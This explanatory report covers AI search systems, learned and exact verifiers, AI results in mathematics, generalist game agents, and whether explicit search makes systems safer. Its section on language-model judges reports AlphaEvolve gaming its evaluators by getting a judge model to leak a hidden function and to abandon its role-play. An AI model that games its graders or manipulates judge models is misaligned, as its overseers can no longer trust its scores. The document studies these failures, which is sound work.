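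*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) tests this separation in a method that generates points on a plane by repeatedly adding noise to them and removing it. A learned verifier steers the intermediate steps, but the final score is exact. The researchers added large errors to the verifier and measured how far the generated points were from the correct distribution. The distance was 2.78 after 512 returns to noise-free points and 1.07 after 32,768, compared with 1.00 for an exact verifier. The errors slowed the search but barely changed where it ended up. Several competing methods did not recover this way, so an exact final score is not enough unless the method uses it properly.

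AlphaProof Nexus likewise uses a model to rank its drafts and Lean to check them. A bad ranking can waste hours of work, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

### Language models as judges

Many tasks have no exact final check, so a learned grader would also have to give the final verdict. Lange and colleagues repeatedly improved the instructions for three language-model verifiers that predict whether a CUDA kernel will fail. The verifiers were right 73 to 82 percent of the time, on sets of only 30 kernels. The system wrote eight kernels at a time and used the verifiers to choose the four most promising to test on hardware, which raised the share that passed by up to 30 percent.

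The same accuracy would be far too low for a final verdict on a hard problem. If 1 percent of answers are good, and a judge is right 80 percent of the time about both good and bad answers, only about 4 percent of the answers it accepts will be good.

Asking several judges to vote helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each judge accepts 95 percent of the right answers and 27 percent of the wrong ones. With one judge, 78 percent of accepted answers are right. With a majority vote of three judges whose mistakes are independent, 85 percent are. Suppose instead that a third of the wrong answers are so plausible that each judge accepts them 80 percent of the time, and that no judge accepts the other wrong answers. One judge still accepts 27 percent of wrong answers overall, but the vote now lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 78 percent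 to 77 percent.

Real judges often share mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight language models. Voting reduced the reliability that a long search could reach on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

Judges can also miss many errors in written mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to check solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted, including some that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier had accepted some of its solutions and rejected others.

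| Attempts needed | Judged wrong by human experts | Judged wrong by DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Judged wrong by Qwen2.5-72B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The rise from 28 to 49 percent fits the false-acceptance formula, because a problem that takes more attempts usually has a lower p. One language model found roughly half as many errors as the people did, and the other about a quarter as many. Rao and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, which would probably find more. But an unreliable search would still look reliable if the judges missed the same errors.

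A search can also find weaknesses in a judge, just as AlphaEvolve found them in numerical integration. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' side experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that tried to identify a hidden mathematical function by asking a cheap language model simple questions about it. The highest-scoring programs got the model to reveal the function. The researchers stopped this by limiting the model to answering "yes" or "no", but many of its answers were wrong.

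In a second experiment, cheap language models simulated the guards in a logic puzzle with a prize of $110. AlphaEvolve quickly found a strategy that should have won every time, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the questions. AlphaEvolve then raised its score by changing the wording, and eventually by getting the models to abandon their roles, which avoided the puzzle instead of solving it.

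A network trained by reinforcement learning still needs a reliable verifier even without programmed search, because rewarding wrong answers can build those mistakes into its weights. Rao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on its accepted solutions. Its average score on five mathematics tests was 21.7 when those solutions came from two attempts per problem and 20.7 when they came from sixteen, even though sixteen attempts produced three times as many training examples. The gap is small, and false acceptances may not explain all of it. The researchers also blame learning from very rare solutions, which requires large changes to the network.

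### Tasks without a trustworthy check

Even in mathematics, automatic checking covers only part of the work. AlphaEvolve found new examples of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite spaces of three, four and five dimensions. Deep Think, a Gemini reasoning system, wrote proofs of their sizes. AlphaProof translated the proof for a three-dimensional case into Lean. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The researchers also had no exact formula for the size to compare with computed examples, so they checked the proof by hand.

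Tests can check what a program does with particular inputs, but checks for whether it is secure or easy to maintain are much weaker. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones also tended to be harder to read. Whether such flaws matter depends on how the program is used. A person can easily discard a bad draft of a small tool, but a hidden flaw in a payment system could cost a company far more than it saved on programming.

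In a laboratory, experiments provide the final check, but each one takes time and materials, and measurements contain errors. Using a learned simulator to choose experiments can reduce the number needed, but the simulator can't safely replace experiments on materials or under conditions unlike those in its training data, where its predictions are least reliable.

In long tasks, it is also hard to tell which steps mattered, even when the final result is clear. *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares AlphaGo's training with reinforcement learning for language models. In Go, the search suggests a better move at every turn, whereas a language model may write more than 100,000 tokens before it gets a reward. Simple training methods then have to use that reward to identify the tokens that made the difference.

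A business plan combines most of these problems. Its results may take years to appear and depend partly on luck and competitors. Nobody can restart the same market to try a second plan, and the owners, staff and customers may disagree about whether the first one succeeded.

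## What search systems and general models have each achieved in mathematics and algorithms

AI systems have produced many new results in mathematics and algorithms, where a program can often check or score an answer. At first, most came from systems with a programmed search. Since 2025, general language models have taken over much of the work on proofs. The report of each result describes one success in detail but has no controlled comparison. For each result, it matters what the system searched, whether a verifier guided the work or only checked the finished answer, and what people supplied.

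### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 both used formal checking to guide their work. After people had translated the problems into formal language, AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 used its own symbolic engine. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal version, by adding a point to the diagram that created the pairs of similar triangles needed for the proof. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

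The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the answers by the contest's rules. The score was at silver-medal level, but AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

Google DeepMind also tried a Gemini-based system on the same problems in ordinary language, and described the results only as promising. A year later, this approach had overtaken the formal one. At the 2025 contest, an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit, reaching the gold-medal standard. Both wrote their proofs in English, so nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language, but people had to mark the answers.

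Both developers' accounts are consistent with some kind of search. Google DeepMind said that Deep Think explored several solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. It also gave the model good solutions to other problems and some general hints. Hassabis describes the method only as "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". OpenAI's model had no outside tools, and the company credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation during the exam. These descriptions are too brief to show whether a program outside the network compared candidate solutions.

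### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery, made in 2025, is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found that 2-by-2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

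People chose the problem and supplied the evaluator and a standard program that uses numerical optimisation to look for matrix multiplication methods. AlphaEvolve searched among versions of that program. The evaluator guided this search by scoring each version on how few multiplications were needed in the method it found. Anyone can check the final method exactly by multiplying out the algebra.

Later in 2025, the computer scientists Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted the method into one that needs only ordinary fractions, not complex numbers, and still uses 48 multiplications.

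The same method works on larger matrices when it is applied recursively to blocks. Multiplying two n × n matrices, where n = 4^k, then takes 48^k multiplications, or about n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method. Mathematicians already knew methods with an exponent of about 2.37 for extremely large matrices, so AlphaEvolve's result was a record for one small size and not for matrix multiplication in general.

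### AlphaEvolve in use

Google's engineers now use AlphaEvolve regularly, according to a report that Google DeepMind published in May 2026. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, writes in the report that AlphaEvolve proposed a counterintuitive circuit that went straight into the next generation of the company's AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, a small, fast memory. Similar work had previously taken people months. It also changed how Google's Spanner database reorganises stored data, so that saving the same amount of data now requires 20 percent less writing to storage.

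AlphaEvolve has also produced gains outside Google's own systems. The transport company FM Logistic used it to find routes 10.4 percent more efficient than its previous, heavily optimised ones, saving over 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. In work on electricity grids, AlphaEvolve raised the rate at which a trained neural network found workable plans from 14 to over 88 percent. In mathematics, it improved lower bounds for some Ramsey numbers, which concern the patterns that any sufficiently large network must contain. One suitable network is enough to prove such a bound, and a program can check that network.

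Each of these tasks has a numerical score to improve. Google DeepMind presents them as AlphaEvolve's most significant successes, so they don't show how often the system succeeds. The report also doesn't compare AlphaEvolve with a simple loop in which a general model revises one program. The equal-budget experiments on contest problems suggest that such a loop might have found some of the same improvements, though a chip design that takes days of search is quite different from a contest problem.

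### OpenAI's proofs

OpenAI's 2026 results came from general models. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), staff were evaluating an unreleased model in May when it disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company began training another model on 28 August. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 21 September this model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems.

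On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. They conclude that, at that cost, OpenAI could not have used the swarms of 10,000 agents it had used before.

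The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, it fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 234. That is about 6 percent of all the problems it attempted. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the model spent about 12,000 hours in total, or roughly 51 hours per full solution.

Lean had a different role here than in AlphaProof, which writes every proof in Lean from the first step. Only 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, so the rest can't have come from a search that required Lean to accept a complete proof. The company promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

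One proof in the release settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a set of rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one determines the value of the other. In some games nearly all the rules can hold at once, and in others hardly any can. The conjecture states that telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimisation problems, it is therefore NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard technique gives.

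The proof has a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She also said that it invents "a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the two she compared it with. A code here is a way of writing down an answer so that a few random checks will expose errors. Her account is evidence that such models can do more than recombine known constructions, though it can't show how many other constructions the model tried first.

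The release also included a way to multiply n-by-n matrices in about n^(9/4), or n^2.25, steps. Aaronson notes that it uses a completely different approach from the methods behind the old exponent of 2.37. Three weeks later, Shpilka (2026) published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI published a 111-page proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can achieve a lower one. Maier explains that this disproves the long-standing conjecture that multiplying matrices takes hardly longer than writing down their entries (*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

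AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications and OpenAI's exponent of 9/4 are results about different problems. A method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices is a finite object, and an evaluator can reward a search for reducing the number of multiplications from 50 to 49 and then to 48. The statement that no method beats 9/4 covers infinitely many methods, so no example can prove it. There is also no obvious way to score a partial proof, so an evolutionary search would have had little to guide it. The exponent, however, describes how the work grows for very large matrices and doesn't provide a better method for 4-by-4 ones.

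OpenAI's October announcement covers the computation per result and the number of problems attempted, and comes with summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. It does not explain how the company trained the model, or whether a program generated several attempts at each problem and chose among them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from a known "trivial" set, lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Zeros further from this line would allow the number of primes below x to differ more from its predicted value. One of OpenAI's October proofs had excluded zeros with a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers the limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, ignoring smaller factors, the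 limit falls from 10^14 to 10^8.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its language model Claude, asked to settle the hypothesis, had failed but found a smaller new result about the zeta function. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, was one of two staff mathematicians who examined that result. On 20 November, he released a proof of the full hypothesis that he and Claude had found together.

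Alpöge did much more than write a prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he began in a simpler setting and then steered Claude toward another that might let them combine two ideas. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. The argument builds on Stepanov's method, which proves a related hypothesis using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same points. "Many times over" has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which carry certain functions from one group of symmetries to another.

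A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines with some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. He acknowledges that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. His contribution was therefore mainly choosing the direction, and he relied on Lean for the details.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. The checks addressed the weaknesses that earlier searches had exploited in their evaluators. Volunteers wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib's definitions, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. They also exported the proof as inert data, so that any malicious code in the source files could not affect it, and ran several proof checkers on it. Two of these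 checkers have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof.

These checks came after the work was finished. Lean's error messages must also have helped Claude write the code, since so much code could hardly have compiled without them, but that doesn't mean Lean helped find the idea. AlphaProof uses a formula to select which lines of proof deserve more effort, while here Alpöge made many of those decisions. Quanta Magazine, cited in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasted this repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's results, most of which came from one prompt.

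### Two explanations for the same successes

| Result | Search during the work | Verifier | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Olympiad | Tree search over Lean tactics; a geometry engine | Formal checking throughout, then human markers | Formal versions of the problems |
| 2025 Olympiad | Parallel solutions in Deep Think; extra computation in OpenAI's model | Human markers afterwards | For Deep Think, sample solutions and hints |
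| 48 multiplications | Evolution of a program that itself searches | An evaluator throughout | Starting program and evaluator |
| OpenAI's October proofs | Usually one prompt to one agent; selection among attempts not described in the announcement | Complete Lean proofs for 42 percent at release | The problems and prompts |
| Riemann hypothesis | Repeated work by Alpöge and Claude | Lean, then independent checkers | The direction of the search |

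In two years, theorem proving moved from a system built around Lean to general models that also write essays and software. AlphaProof Nexus suggests the same trend, since its simplest loop matched its most elaborate agent on nine problems. Google has not replaced AlphaEvolve in a comparable way, although a general model also generates AlphaEvolve's ideas.

One explanation is that larger networks have learned to reason well enough to need no search around them. Another is that the results still depend heavily on search and a verifier, but in ways that a finished proof doesn't show.

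Training is one such place, because a developer can reward a model for answers that a verifier accepts, as DeepSeek did with R1. The finished model can then solve problems without the verifier, just as AlphaGo Zero's network could play without search after learning from billions of searches. If general models were trained this way, they still relied on exact checks, but during training.

Developers can also sample many attempts. Suppose one model proves a theorem in 98 percent of its attempts and another in 2 percent. If Lean checks 200 independent attempts by the weaker model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 percent. Both developers could then publish equally good proofs, and a reader could not tell from the proofs which model was stronger.

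A model can also search within a single long answer, by trying an approach, finding a flaw and going back. No program outside the network manages this process, so it is not explicit search. Three hours of computation is enough time to do a lot of it. If OpenAI's model works this way, supporters of scaling would be right that the network has absorbed the search, and critics would be right that search was necessary all along.

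In the October release, a single prompt and a cost below $1,000 make a huge programmed search unlikely for most of the results, and the lack of Lean proofs makes an AlphaProof-style search unlikely for more than half. The results could still have come from a few dozen parallel attempts or from a model trained with a verifier. Comparing the 2026 models with AlphaProof in 2024 doesn't reveal much about the effect of search, because AlphaProof's network had only 3 billion parameters and the newer models also differ in training and computation. A tree search around one of the 2026 models might do better than the model alone.

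Measuring success rates under controlled conditions would distinguish between the explanations better than collecting more successes. OpenAI could run its model again on the same 4,000 problems, allowing one attempt each and no outside tools. Sampling would explain most of the record if the share of problems with a result fell from 9 to 1 percent, but little of it if the share fell only to 8 percent. Testing the effect of verifiers in training would cost far more, because it would require training two models that differ only in the source of their rewards.

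The reason for the recent progress affects what to expect outside mathematics. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) considers a world in which AI models solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. These predictions are compatible, because a wedding plan has no definite test. If verifiers in training explain most of the recent progress, models should do worse on tasks that are hard to check. If the models have learned to reason in general, they should also get better at tasks like planning a wedding.

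## Tests of whether one trained agent can do many tasks

A system that could both prove theorems and plan weddings with one set of trained weights would be a general agent. AlphaZero and MuZero are general in a different sense. Developers can use the same algorithm for many games, but they have to train a new network for each one. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys game-playing systems and concludes that reusing an algorithm does not show that a trained agent can transfer to other games. Success on new levels of a familiar game does not show this either.

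### One algorithm, many networks

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of chess, shogi and Go. Each network started from random weights and trained for 700,000 steps, with almost the same settings. The shogi network overtook Elmo, a champion shogi program, in less than two hours. The chess network overtook Stockfish in four hours, and the Go network overtook AlphaGo Lee in eight. AlphaZero could therefore learn another game quickly and with little human work beyond supplying the rules, but nothing it learned in one game helped it with the next.

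MuZero's algorithm covers 60 games: Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. It too trained separately for each. Schrittwieser and colleagues kept some settings the same for board games and Atari and changed others:

| Setting | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Training batches | 1 million | 1 million |
| Steps predicted ahead in training | 5 | 5 |
| Examples per batch | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Simulations per search | 800 | 50 |
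| Input | Last 8 positions (100 in chess) | Last 32 screens and actions |
| Weight on rewards one step later | 1 | 0.997 |

Atari needed fewer simulations because it has far fewer possible actions at each step. The resulting networks beat the best earlier Atari system in 42 of the 57 games. A later algorithm, DreamerV3, needed even less adjustment. According to Luo and colleagues, it used one configuration for more than 150 tasks but learned a separate model and policy for each.

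### What a Go player can do that AlphaZero can't

Marcus objected in 2018 that this kind of generality is much narrower than a person's. Someone who plays Go can say whether the position is symmetrical, whether there are more black stones than white, or where to play to lose territory on purpose. They can also play on a board of another size or shape without relearning the game, and quickly learn the rules of a new game. Marcus also saw no evidence that AlphaZero could use anything it had learned in one game to play another.

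Some of these limits come from AlphaZero's inputs and outputs. Its Go network outputs only 362 move probabilities and a value, so it can't output the number of black stones even if it computes that number internally. A small added program might recover the count from the network's internal numbers. Adapting the network to another board size would be harder, because its input is a 19-by-19 grid.

Changing the goal of a game causes a deeper problem for AlphaZero, because its value estimates assume that both players are trying to win. A programmer could make it lose on purpose by having it choose the moves it values least, but its estimates would be unreliable in a game that both players are trying to lose.

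Marcus was reasoning from AlphaZero's design and had no experiment to cite. He wrote flatly that the program could not answer such questions or play on another board without retraining, but later in the same paper he said it "might" need retraining for a new board or goal.

### Chess with unfamiliar pieces and goals

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, from October 2025, tests similar changes on a chess network that plays without search. The researchers trained it to copy Stockfish's preferred move in about 525 million positions. They first removed every position whose set of pieces can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece, such as a position with three white queens. The network could choose illegal moves, so the researchers could measure how well it had learned the rules.

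All of the network's moves were legal in ordinary positions, as were 97 percent with extra pieces on the board and 90 percent on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. But on those artificial boards, it chose Stockfish's preferred move only 2 percent of the time. Its learned ability to make legal moves carried over to strange positions much better than its ability to choose good ones.

The researchers then had the network play whole games of standard chess and two variants, Chess960 and Horde. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. For each type of chess, the network played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 to 4 out of 20. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because White has no king to checkmate, so the researchers replaced it with a related program,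 Fairy-Stockfish.

| Type of chess | Network's place among six players | Elo compared with level 1 | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3rd | +214 | 99.9% |
| Chess960 | 5th | −24 | 99.4% |
| Horde | 6th | −289 | 96.0% |

Shuffling the back row lowered the network's rating by 238 points relative to the level 1 engine. On the website Lichess, however, where it played a mixture of people and programs, it did no worse at Chess960 (rated 1,571) than at standard chess (1,550). The researchers suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, while Stockfish searches each position the same way whatever the starting arrangement. If so, people are less flexible than Marcus's comparison implies, at least in chess.

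Horde was a harsher test, partly because the network received only the position and was not told that the goal had changed. Programmers had given Fairy-Stockfish the new rules, and a person would have been told them too. The paper reports that the network still won 76 of its 500 Horde games.

These results don't show how AlphaZero would do with its search switched on. If programmers gave it a simulator with the new rules, the search could find some good moves that the network would miss. But in Hamrick and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar mazes, an exact simulator closed only part of the gap.

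### Many games in one network

Other researchers have trained one network on many tasks from the start. The best-known early example is Gato, from 2022, which Luo and colleagues describe as a single policy that played Atari games, controlled robots and handled language. It learned by imitating recorded examples and did not use tree search.

*UniZero* (2024) tried the same with a MuZero-style agent. The scores below are for eight Atari games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's level.

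| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| MuZero, one network for all eight games | 0.22 |
| UniZero, eight separate networks | 0.32 |
| UniZero, one network for all eight games | 0.46 |

The shared UniZero network gained most in Alien, perhaps because that game resembles Ms. Pacman, which was also in the set. But the shared network was larger than the separate ones, so sharing may not explain the whole improvement.

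With more games, the advantage nearly disappeared. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that a shared UniZero network learned Pong steadily, but its score in Seaquest, a more complex game, rose and then collapsed. A change to the weights that helps in one game can hurt performance in another, and easy games can dominate the training. The paper's new agent, ScaleZero, reduces this conflict by sending each input through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts.

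One ScaleZero network played 26 Atari games about as well as 26 separate UniZero networks. Its mean score was slightly higher (0.39 versus 0.38) but its median was lower (0.16 versus 0.21), so it did better in a few games and worse in the typical one. Comparisons on 18 simulated control tasks and four text adventures were also roughly even.

These scores are low because the benchmark allows very little practice. MuZero's median was about 20 on the same scale after 20 billion frames of play. The experiments therefore show that one searching agent can learn many games, but not that it can master them as MuZero's separate networks did.

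They also test only games that the agents had trained on, which makes it hard to tell a broad skill from a collection of narrow ones. An engineer could put 60 trained MuZero networks in one file and add a switch that recognised the game. The result would count as one agent and play all 60 games, but it would be no better at a 61st than one of those networks alone. UniZero has separate output layers for each game and ScaleZero has its experts, so both could partly resemble such a collection. Testing them on an unfamiliar game would show how closely they resemble one.

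### Games the agent has not seen

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) tests an agent in Minecraft and in ASKA, a Viking survival game, neither of which was part of its game training. The agent is a small Gemini model that watches the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse, with no programmed search. It trained on ten three-dimensional games and research environments, first by imitating people and then by trial and reward.

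SIMA 2 succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 types of Minecraft task, compared with two for its predecessor. Its overall success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than its predecessor's in both Minecraft and another game, ASKA. People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempt at about 32 percent of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19 percent of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The researchers think SIMA 2 is approaching the level of these first-time players.

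But the comparison uses first attempts because people learned each game within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners. SIMA 2 needed further training to improve in ASKA. Gemini set it tasks and graded videos of its attempts, and SIMA 2 then trained on the graded attempts. Nobody had to write a reward for each task, but the method depends on a language model's grades.

Much of SIMA 2's breadth comes from Gemini. For example, Gemini already had a lot of information about Minecraft, because the game is common on the internet. But general knowledge was not enough. Without game training, the small Gemini model that SIMA 2 is built on succeeded at only 3.2 percent of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 percent. Game training also lowered the model's scores by 8 percent on a coding test, 15 percent on a mathematics test and 20 percent on a science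 test. The researchers call this a minor loss, but a 20 percent drop is large for an agent meant to be general.

How well an agent transfers to a new game depends on how similar that game is to those it was trained on. In *GameWAM* (2026), a model trained on Minecraft played VoxeLibre, a closely related game, with no further training. It chopped down trees in 85 percent of attempts but killed a cow in only 10 percent. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52 percent higher than that of models trained from scratch. This is a relative gain, for example from 40 to about 61 percent.

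Luo and colleagues also describe an experiment with 120 training set-ups that varied the amount of data, the variety of games and the size of the model. Training on a wider variety of games helped in related games but much less in distant ones. Skill with the controls carried over more widely than knowledge of a particular game world. This resembles the chess result, where the network followed the rules in strange positions but often played badly.

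### Language models as general agents

Language models can do many more kinds of tasks than any of these game-playing agents, and people can give them a new goal by writing a sentence. The models can easily answer Marcus's questions about the number of stones or the symmetry of a board if they read the position correctly.

General-purpose language models have been much weaker at chess than programs built for it. According to Dionisopoulos and colleagues, even strong reasoning models often made illegal moves or simple blunders in a 2025 chess exhibition, which OpenAI's o3 won. An older OpenAI model that predicts the next move directly has an estimated rating of about 1,700, while the leading engines are rated about 3,400 to 3,700. The rating scales differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

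This evidence covers models up to 2025, and newer ones may play much better. The models' weakness also seems to come partly from their training, which rarely emphasises chess. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that beat a 120-billion-parameter one on several chess tests. A language model that can run programs could also call the chess engine Stockfish, and the combined system would then play excellent chess without the language model having learned how.

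Writing programs has already helped language models in other games. Luo and colleagues report that four agents using Gemini 4 wrote 2,783 programs and defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's main challenge, in about 27 hours. This was a single run on the easy setting, and a software library carried out the agents' basic movements.

Slow responses remain a problem. In tests on six types of game, GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds to respond. It beat a faster model in five of the six types when the game paused for each decision. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, compared with 13.5 for the faster model.

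Language models can also help a search program learn new games. In a method called Code World Models, a language model reads a game's rules and some recorded play, then writes a program that finds the legal moves, computes the next position and recognises the end of the game. These are the three things AlphaZero's search needs the rules for. Twin, another system Luo and colleagues describe, starts without the rules. It builds a simulator from what happens when it acts, checks it against earlier observations, and searches inside it. These systems suggest that explicit search doesn't have to rely on people to build in each game's rules, though Marcus was right that AlphaZero did.

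AlphaEvolve similarly gets its breadth from a language model. It can use the same Gemini weights for matrix multiplication and chip circuits without retraining, although each problem usually needs a new evaluator.

### Breadth of algorithm and breadth of agent

The table places each system by what its developers have demonstrated. An agent's tasks count only if the same trained weights can do them.

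| | Agent does one task | Agent does many tasks of one kind | Agent does many kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm built for one game or subject** | AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero | AlphaProof, AlphaProof Nexus | None |
| **Algorithm used for several games or subjects** | AlphaZero, MuZero, DreamerV3 | UniZero, ScaleZero, NitroGen, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve | Gato, SIMA 2, general language models |

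Some placements are debatable. AlphaProof Nexus contains a general language model, but the system around it produces only Lean proofs. AlphaEvolve's problems come from many subjects, but the task is always to write a program that raises a score.

To move a system down a row, developers would have to train the same algorithm on a new subject and report everything they changed. Silver and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero's algorithm when they removed its use of board symmetry and trained it on chess and shogi as AlphaZero. AlphaProof's algorithm could also move down a row if it learned to plan chemical reactions, with a chemistry simulator in place of Lean.

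To show that a system belongs in a column further to the right, a test must keep its weights fixed and change the task. The size of the change matters. Luo and colleagues cite Atari experiments in which agents failed when only the mode of a familiar game changed. AlphaZero would move one column to the right if its Go network could also play well on a 13-by-13 board or under different rules. Training ScaleZero without one Atari game and then running it on that game would test whether its place in the middle column extends to games it has not practised.

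A fair test would also give people the same instructions and amount of practice as the agent. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark used with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, puts agents in unfamiliar games without written instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. The equivalent test for AlphaEvolve would describe a problem in ordinary language and supply no evaluator. AlphaEvolve would have to write its own, and experts would then check whether a high score meant that the problem had been solved.

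## Whether explicit search makes a system safer

The person who writes an evaluator decides what counts as success in a search. Some researchers think this makes explicit search safer, because a system that plans toward a written objective should be easier to inspect and control than a network whose goals are somewhere in its weights. Others answer that the networks inside a search system are just as hard to understand, and that a stronger search does more harm when the objective is wrong. Go programs provide the best experimental evidence, because researchers have tested attacks on them with many different amounts of search.

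### What people can read, set and check

Suppose a warehouse robot scores each plan by

cost = minutes taken + 1,000 × probability of hitting a person

Plan A takes 10 minutes with a 1 percent risk, so its total is 10 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 20. Plan B takes 14 minutes with a 0.1 percent risk, so its total is 14 + 1,000 × 0.001 = 15, and the search chooses B. An engineer can see why, and can raise the weight on risk from 1,000 to 10,000 if the robot still takes too many risks. Developers of an end-to-end learned agent have no such number to change, so they have to train the agent further and then test whether it became more cautious in the way they wanted.

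The search can also log plan A and its score before the robot moves, so a person can check what the search rejected. Engineers can lower the search budget, which usually makes the system weaker. They can also put a verifier between the search and the motors, so that the robot carries out only plans that pass a fixed check, such as a speed limit near people.

Lean is the clearest example of such a check. Once Lean has accepted a proof from AlphaProof, a mathematician can trust the proof without trusting AlphaProof. This protection comes from Lean rather than the search, so a proof that a language model wrote in one attempt is just as trustworthy if Lean accepts it. The argument from verifiers is therefore a reason to use them with any agent, with or without a programmed search.

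### Three designs that separate prediction from goals

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out the best-known design of this kind. A learned world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores the predictions, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest cost. Designers write part of the cost by hand, including safety guardrails, and a trained critic estimates future costs. The planning resembles MuZero's, except that MuZero gets its rewards from a game.

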